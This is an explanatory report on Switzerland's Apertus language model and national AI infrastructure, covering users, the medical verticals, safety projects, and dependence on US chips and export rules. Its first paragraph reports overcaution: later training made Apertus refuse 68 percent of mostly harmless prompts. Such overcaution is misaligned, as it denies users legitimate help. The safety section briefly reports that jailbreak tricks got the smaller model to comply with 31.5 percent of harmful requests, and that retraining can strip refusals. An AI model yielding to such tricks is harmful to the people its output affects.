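Apertus also gets many facts wrong. The larger model gave false answers to 60 percent of the team's short factual questions about real people, places and things, compared with 54 percent for version 1.0. It declined 88 percent of questions about things that do not exist, an improvement from 62 percent. Later training also made it overcautious, raising its refusal rate from 3 to 68 percent on prompts that sound harmful but mostly aren't.

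### Smaller versions

Many users can't run even the smaller model, so the team has made compact ones through distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues ran 1.7 trillion tokens through the 8-billion-parameter Apertus (*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, 2026). At each position they saved the 256 most likely next tokens with their probabilities, which filled 1.5 petabytes even after compression. They then trained students with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, mostly on these probabilities and partly on the actual next token. The probabilities contain more information than the actual next token alone, so the students need less text.

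Making all three students took just under 12 percent of the computation used to train the teacher. On five multilingual tests, the largest student averaged 47 percent, compared with 53 percent for its teacher and 52 percent for Qwen3-4B. Panferov and colleagues also stored the parameters with fewer bits (quantisation) so that the models fit on phones and other small devices. They call the family Apertus v1.1, and it appears to be the set of 16 compact models that CSCS calls Apertus Mini.

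### Who uses it

Ibrahim reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Swissinfo had put the figure at over one million around the start of the year. Downloads are a weak measure of use, since one user can download a model many times and many people never use it after downloading it. Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 external deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions, which are better evidence of interest but still poor evidence of how many people benefit.

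The canton of Ticino uses Apertus on an in-house service to translate administrative documents, so sensitive files do not go to a commercial provider. Its migration office, which handles personal documents in many languages, benefits most. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses a locally hosted copy of the model to prepare political news and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages in its SEA-LION project and chose it partly because researchers can check its training data.

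Ordinary users can try the model through a free chat service, introduced in Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), or in Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton. Lumo users can choose to send feedback to the Apertus researchers, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). This feedback could help a lot, because an academic team never sees the millions of conversations that commercial developers learn from.

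Companies that have tested Apertus disagree about whether it is ready. Artificialy, a Ticino firm that builds AI systems for clients, told Ibrahim that it often prefers Apertus for translation, but one of its managers estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Liip, a Zurich agency, tried the model in a search tool that answers citizens' questions. Liip found version 1.5 more useful than version 1.0 but still too likely to make statements that the retrieved sources didn't support, and had not used Apertus in any client project. For now, Apertus best suits organisations that need translation or simple text work and have a strong reason to keep the data on their own machines.

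### Meditron and the other verticals

Health has produced the most results of the five verticals. Meditron is a family of medical language models meant to help doctors and nurses make clinical decisions. A hospital can adapt an open model to its needs and run it locally, so staff can include sensitive patient data without sending it to an outside company. In June 2026, EPFL presented MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building such models, with Apertus as one of the base models.

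More than 300 health professionals evaluated Meditron in 2025 using hypothetical cases, Swissinfo reported. A doctor involved in the work said the high participation reflected scepticism about the results as well as interest. Lausanne University Hospital planned to start testing Meditron in its emergency room in May 2026. That trial would provide much better evidence, since hypothetical cases lack the time pressure and incomplete information of real emergencies. No results from the trial appear in the July announcement of Apertus 1.5 or in Ibrahim's September review.

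The list of funded projects does not name Meditron, but Meditron's coordinator, Mary-Anne Hartley of EPFL, leads a project called Clintextualization, which may support some of the same work. Of two other medical projects, one aims to build a model that interprets three-dimensional radiology scans, and the other aims to build a platform that combines tissue images with genetic data to personalise cancer treatment.

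The other four verticals have also won grants, but their results are much less visible. The education project aims to build teaching methods into language models for engineering students, and one of the robotics projects is on surgery. When Public AI announced Apertus 1.5, it said the initiative would continue exploring models for law, climate, health and education. Individual research groups may well have published models that these announcements leave out, but the initiative itself has so far delivered a general language model and the beginnings of a medical one.

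### Two safety projects

COMPL-AI++, led by Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, is a framework for testing whether language models are safe and comply with the law. Its name suggests that it builds on COMPL-AI, an earlier framework from ETH Zurich and partners that turned the requirements of the EU's AI Act into technical tests. The initiative lists only the project's title and leads, so it is unclear which tests it adds. Such tests would help public bodies that, like Ticino, have to assess a model before giving it personal files.

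Robert West of EPFL leads *From Training a Model to Raising a Model*, a project with partners in Canada, Germany and the United States. It proposes "student–teacher pretraining" as a path to safe AI. The initiative has not described the method on its project list, but the title suggests that a teacher would guide the model while it first learns from text. Developers usually do most safety training after that stage.

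The timing of safety training could matter for Apertus. According to EPFL's report, the team concentrated this training in the final stages, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals with further training. The smaller Apertus 1.5 complied with 31.5 percent of harmful requests in a test that used human-written tricks to get around its safeguards. The team's main defence against malicious use is that the model is not capable enough to help much. That defence will weaken as Apertus improves, so the initiative has a practical reason to find out whether West's approach produces good behaviour that is harder to remove.

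## How far the infrastructure is sovereign, public and open

Robert West was also due to present his project at a November 2026 conference on AI sovereignty, in a talk on alignment "as a Sovereignty Problem". EPFL's Center for Digital Trust organised the conference. Its *AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines a country as sovereign if it can decide how it builds, buys and uses AI, can change provider, and manages its dependencies on others. The centre adds that for middle powers this means strategic autonomy rather than independence.

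CSCS director Thomas Schulthess told Netzwoche that it is possible to be digitally sovereign without being autonomous. He and C4DT use "autonomy" in different senses, but both accept that Switzerland will keep buying from abroad. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, told Swissinfo that true sovereignty would require control at every level of the supply chain, which he called "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland".

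Under the looser definition, almost anything can pass as sovereign. In ti&m's *Digital sovereignty has become a marketing concept*, the lawyer Christian Laux complained that the term is overloaded and said he would rather examine real dependencies. For Alps and Apertus, that means examining what Switzerland could still do if a supplier raised its prices, refused to sell or withdrew a product.

### Who controls each layer

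| Layer | Who controls it | Could Switzerland switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia (US) | To AMD, which is also American |
| Network | HPE (US) | Realistically only with a new machine |
| Machine | CSCS runs it, HPE built it | At the next purchase |
| System software | Open-source developers, Nvidia, HPE and CSCS | In part |
| Electricity | Swiss utilities | Yes |
| Training data | Mostly websites; CSCS stores copies | Copies remain usable |
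| Model | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | No need to |
| Skilled staff | Swiss institutions employ them | They can leave |

Chips are the least sovereign part of the infrastructure. According to Swissinfo, 90 percent of the world's AI models use Nvidia's chips. Alps has a few AMD GPUs, so CSCS has some experience with the main alternative, but it would still be subject to US export law if it switched to AMD.

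Switzerland is also expanding its own chip-making. Netzwoche's *EPFL und CSEM bauen gemeinsame Infrastruktur für Halbleiter auf* (2026) describes Alpine Twin Fab, a facility that EPFL is setting up with the research centre CSEM. It will take chips from prototype to small production runs, but won't supply a supercomputer. The US arms company Lockheed Martin is providing CHF 48 million for it as part of Switzerland's deal to buy F-35 fighter jets. CSCS is also adding IBM as another American supplier and will host one of its most modern quantum computers, according to Netzwoche's *ETH Zürich hostet neuen IBM-Quantencomputer* (2026).

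CSCS's control over software depends on whether it can change the code. When the communication library libfabric slowed down Apertus, CSCS and its suppliers could fix it. But a bug that filled GPU memory with old files went away only when Nvidia released a new driver.

Electricity is the layer that most clearly passes C4DT's test of whether Switzerland can change provider. Five bidders competed to supply CSCS from 2029 to 2033, and Zurich's city utility beat the Lugano utility that has held the contract. The Zurich utility offered CHF 76.60 per megawatt hour, according to Inside IT's *Nach 16 Jahren* (2026). The contract is large, because CSCS needs at least as much electricity as the nearby municipalities of Massagno and Capriasca combined, according to Corriere del Ticino's *AIL perde il contratto per alimentare i supercomputer del Centro di calcolo* (2026).

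Data is harder to classify. The text used to train Apertus comes largely from foreign websites, whose owners can refuse further crawling, but nobody can remotely delete the copies in Lugano. Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputer fed with a vast trove of NASA data* (2026) says that 100 petabytes of climate and environmental data from NASA, the US space agency, have moved to Alps. Those copies would also survive a change in US policy, although new measurements would still have to come from NASA.

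C4DT counts 110.5 AI researchers and developers per 100,000 inhabitants in Switzerland, the highest rate in the world. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Zurich, and such companies want engineers who learned to train a large model on Alps.

### The US rule on chip exports

The Biden administration showed how exposed the chip layer is in January 2025, a few days before leaving office. It issued a rule on the export of advanced AI chips, with these main terms, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025):

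- Eighteen close allies and partners could buy without restriction.
- Most other countries could each import the equivalent of up to 50,000 advanced GPUs, or 100,000 if their governments signed a security arrangement with the US.
- Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.
- An organisation that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 GPUs over two years.

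Switzerland was not among the eighteen. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*, economics minister Guy Parmelin said the government did not understand why, and wondered whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow Swiss development. The Swiss science and technology association CH++ protested in *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential* that almost all other European countries were exempt. That was an exaggeration, because only twelve were exempt, and Austria and Poland were also left out.

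CH++ put the Swiss cap at around 16,500 chips for 2025 to 2027, which appears to be the same limit as the official 50,000. The rule capped computing power, and CH++ converted that cap into a number of the latest chips, each about three times as powerful as the ones the White House had in mind.

Replacing Alps with an equally powerful machine would have used about 22 percent of the Swiss allowance under that cap, because each of its 10,752 GPUs is roughly equivalent to the White House's unit of measurement. CH++ expected the country's 20 largest companies to need around 60 percent. The remaining 40 percent or so would have covered a machine about twice as powerful as Alps, but that would have left almost nothing for other universities, hospitals or smaller firms, apart from small orders exempt from the cap.

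CSCS could perhaps have sought the larger allowance for approved organisations, but a research centre with users from many countries might have struggled to meet the conditions. These included checks on ownership, staff and supply chains, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

The Swiss government hired the Washington lobbying firm Akin Gump to help secure access to chips, Swissinfo reported. The cap never took effect, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. One reason, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), was the damage to relations with dozens of countries that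 the rule had downgraded to "second-tier status". CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that the list of exempt countries, still without Switzerland, was in the regulations in late July, because the formal repeal took longer.

The administration had promised a replacement, and in early 2026 it drafted a broader one. Companies would have needed US permission to export AI chips almost anywhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Even close allies might have had to invest in American data centres before they could buy large quantities. Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason.

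Neither version would have shut down Alps, since both concerned new exports, but such restrictions put its replacement at risk. CSCS associate director Maria Grazia Giuffreda told Swissinfo in early 2025 that the centre had enough chips for now, but that lasting restrictions could affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. A supercomputer takes years to plan, and the US government proposed two sets of rules and dropped both within fifteen months. Salathé said it was impossible to plan purchases without knowing whether the orders would go through.

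### US limits on access to models

On 12 June 2026 the US government extended export controls beyond hardware. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied them to the company's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the order covered foreign governments, companies and individuals, including foreign employees of American companies.

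Anthropic could not limit Fable 5 to US citizens, so it cut off everyone, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The law firm describes the directive that led to this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, the most capable available. Anthropic told the Associated Press that the directive did not specify the national security concerns behind it (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

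The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

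The June order is a concrete example of the risk behind one of the Apertus team's main arguments. In Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*, from October 2026, Antoine Bosselut warned that the developers of ChatGPT or Claude could cut off Switzerland overnight. The order cut off every country outside the US, although a government forced the decision. An organisation that has downloaded Apertus can keep using it whatever the US government decides.

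But Apertus would replace only some of what was lost. Salathé (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, called it the best fully open academic model in the world but said it does not compare with commercial models, for resource and legal reasons. A canton could still translate documents with it, but a security team that relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in software would have no Swiss substitute.

Downloaded copies of Qwen or Gemma would also keep working, and both are more capable than Apertus. They may well be the better emergency backup for ordinary office work. But Apertus would let Switzerland keep developing a model at home if Chinese and American companies stopped releasing theirs, because it would still have the data, the training code and people who have used them.

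### Whether the programme is big enough

Alexander Ilic told Swissinfo that Switzerland will probably need 20 to 100 times more computing power within ten years. If Alps is the baseline, a 20-fold increase means about 215,000 of its GPUs, or some 71,000 of the newer chips in CH++'s calculation. Companies and other countries are planning single sites with more chips than that, at 100,000 GPUs each. A 100-fold increase would take about 355,000 of the newer chips. Ilic runs an AI centre that would benefit from the investment, and he did not say how he arrived at the range, so it is better read as a rough guess than as a forecast.

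Under the January 2025 rule, even the lower figure would have exceeded the ordinary cap, which equals less than five times Alps. A machine 100 times as powerful as Alps would also have exceeded the allowance for an approved organisation, by a factor of more than three. The rule set limits only up to 2027, so this is not a prediction, but it suggests that an ambitious Swiss programme would depend heavily on American consent.

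Swissinfo compares Swiss spending with that of Singapore, which has earmarked the equivalent of CHF 1.3 billion for AI projects, about eleven times the combined cost of Alps and the initiative's grant. The comparison is loose because Singapore's figure covers AI projects in general, while the Swiss figure leaves out most university salaries. The money has not made Singapore self-sufficient, since AI Singapore adapts other developers' models, including Apertus.

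Sommer reports in *How Switzerland can move towards an independent digital future* that the federal government paid about CHF 150 million in Microsoft licence fees at the end of 2024 without a public tender. That is seven and a half times the initiative's four-year grant. Sommer writes for Digitale Gesellschaft, an association that campaigns for digital rights and wants the state to buy open software.

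Salathé thinks sovereignty would take much bigger investments, and argues that public money would attract private money, as it did in Silicon Valley in the 1950s and 1960s. He points out that EP27, the federal government's savings package, instead contains cuts to research and innovation.

CSCS does not appear to have announced a successor to Alps. Corriere del Ticino values CSCS's new electricity contract at more than CHF 20 million, enough for at least 52 gigawatt hours a year at the offered price. Alps would use about 62 gigawatt hours if it ran all year at the power it drew in the TOP500 test. CSCS therefore seems to expect its power use in the early 2030s to be broadly similar to today's, unless the contract lets it buy far more. New chips do more work per unit of electricity, but a twentyfold gain seems unlikely.

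A modest programme can be justified without matching anyone's data centres. With six million GPU hours, Switzerland gained a model that can handle some sensitive work and engineers who know how to make the next one. Their knowledge also helps when buying commercial models, because people who have trained a model are harder to mislead about what a commercial one can do. The programme has to continue, though, because engineers move on, chips age, and a model that was two years behind at launch falls further behind without regular updates.

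Adding GPUs to the largest machines would also leave much of the demand unmet. In ICTjournal's *L’infrastructure IA suisse est trop fragmentée* (2026), Sabine Süsstrunk, president of the Swiss Science Council and a dean at EPFL, distinguishes between research on AI and research with AI. Some people who develop models need enormous machines, but most researchers can start on smaller ones, which their own institutions may not have. She considers the existing resources too fragmented and sees a risk that universities will duplicate each other's systems while money is tight.

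### Whom the public infrastructure serves

Public money pays for Alps and a public institution runs it, but access is limited. Researchers compete for grants to use it, companies can pay for access or occasionally join a project, and most citizens benefit only through what others produce with it, such as weather forecasts and Apertus.

Even for academics, moving to Alps can be difficult. In Süsstrunk's example, a researcher who starts on a local system at the University of Geneva and then needs more computing power should not have to rewrite the whole software environment to continue in Lugano. She wants compatible systems and a simpler point of access. She also wants specialists who can turn a historian's question into a choice of tools and an estimate of computing time, because it makes no sense to train every historian as an AI expert. These changes would probably do more to make Alps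 a national facility than giving another university a vote on the steering committee.

To offer a trained model as a public service, someone also has to run it every day, answer users' requests and fix faults. Citizens can reach Apertus through Public AI or Proton, while Ticino runs its own copy. The Confederation is building the Swiss Government Cloud for public authorities and has no plans for it to serve the private sector.

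Private companies are filling some of the gap. In June 2026 a private AI supercomputer opened in Arlesheim, near Basel, for companies, research institutions and public authorities that want to keep their data in Switzerland, according to Netzwoche's *KI-Supercomputer im Baselbiet nimmt Betrieb auf* (2026). The Swiss start-up Giotto sells its own AI system to companies and is now launching one for the general public. Swiss customers can therefore buy domestic AI services that don't rely on Alps.

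Parliament has approved a motion that requires the government to propose a law on sovereign digital infrastructure. The law would let the Confederation help finance and steer this infrastructure, including a cloud service, together with cantons, research institutes and companies. Charles Juillard, a member of the Council of States, the smaller chamber, proposed the motion. His chamber approved it by 31 votes to 11, and the National Council, the larger chamber, followed in September 2026 by 126 to 66.

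The government had opposed the motion, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil national approuve le projet d’infrastructure numérique souveraine* (2026), arguing that existing law already allows federal authorities to provide computing services to others and that much of the work was under way. The National Council's committee had backed the motion by a single vote, and opponents on the committee feared high and unpredictable costs. The council's approval creates neither a budget nor a service, but it is the clearest sign so far that elected politicians, and not only two universities, want such an infrastructure.

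### What openness adds

The Federal Chancellery, which coordinates the government's work, doubts that open models make the country's AI supply more stable. A spokesperson told Swissinfo that volunteer developers around the world maintain models such as Apertus, and that no single company or institution is responsible for them. The spokesperson warned that sovereign technology needs continuous spending on infrastructure and on staff to maintain it.

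The first objection does not fit Apertus well. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS develop the model with paid staff, although outsiders also adapt it. The second release came within eleven months of the first, and version 2 is scheduled for the winter of 2026–27, according to Salathé's slides from May 2026. Having a single responsible company does not guarantee stability either, as Fable 5's users learned in June.

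The point about money is much harder to answer, because the initiative's grant ends in 2028 and an open licence provides no money to release version 3. If the funding stopped, existing copies would still work, but they would become outdated and users would have to find and fix new faults themselves.

Supporters reply that openness gives users options that a subscription does not. A representative of Apertus told the IT company ti&m that organisations can host the model themselves and keep full control of their data. According to Sommer, the US Cloud Act gives American authorities access to data held by American cloud providers, even when the servers are in Switzerland. A canton that runs Apertus on its own machines avoids that problem, though any other downloadable model would also allow this.

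With a fully open model, a court or hospital can also check whether a particular source was in the training data, and a researcher can trace a bias to the text that may have caused it. Martin Jaggi told the Swiss public broadcaster RTS that trust is a benchmark alongside performance and the team tries to earn it through complete transparency.

Anyone may use the code to rebuild Apertus, but repeating the main training run would take about 6 million GPU hours, which few institutions in Switzerland apart from CSCS could supply. Most users can inspect, run and adapt the model, but they still depend on Alps for a new version.

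### Sharing the work with other countries

David Shrier and Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London propose a "federation of sovereign AIs", in which national AI systems would share data, infrastructure and research to cut costs and improve performance. Faisal told Swissinfo that only the US and China can build AI systems from scratch, and that all other countries have to compromise.

"Airbus for AI" is named after the aircraft manufacturer that European states created to compete with American companies. Its initiators, including the computer scientist Joshua Tan, want countries to build AI together in alliances. The analogy is attractive for Switzerland, which has expertise and a working model but lacks the money for a much larger machine. But the analogy is weakened by the fact that Airbus sells its aircraft, whereas a fully open model is free even for countries that contributed nothing.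 Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay.

Pooling also means giving up some control. Partners would have to agree on which languages to favour, what data the law allows and who gets computing time first. A consortium of ten countries might not have given priority to Romansh, which Apertus handles well. Partners could sensibly share the expensive general training and leave each country to adapt the result, much as AI Singapore has done with Apertus.

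European countries already pool money for computers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Its JUPITER system is among the world's ten most powerful, and a second machine of that class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Switzerland has joined such pooling before, as a member of the consortium behind LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. Süsstrunk places machines that researchers can use through international collaborations in the top tier of Swiss research computing, alongside Alps.

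Access to machines such as JUPITER would give Swiss researchers more capacity and a fallback if Alps were full or its replacement came late. It would do less to reduce dependence on American chips, because JUPITER uses the same Nvidia GH200 chips as Alps.
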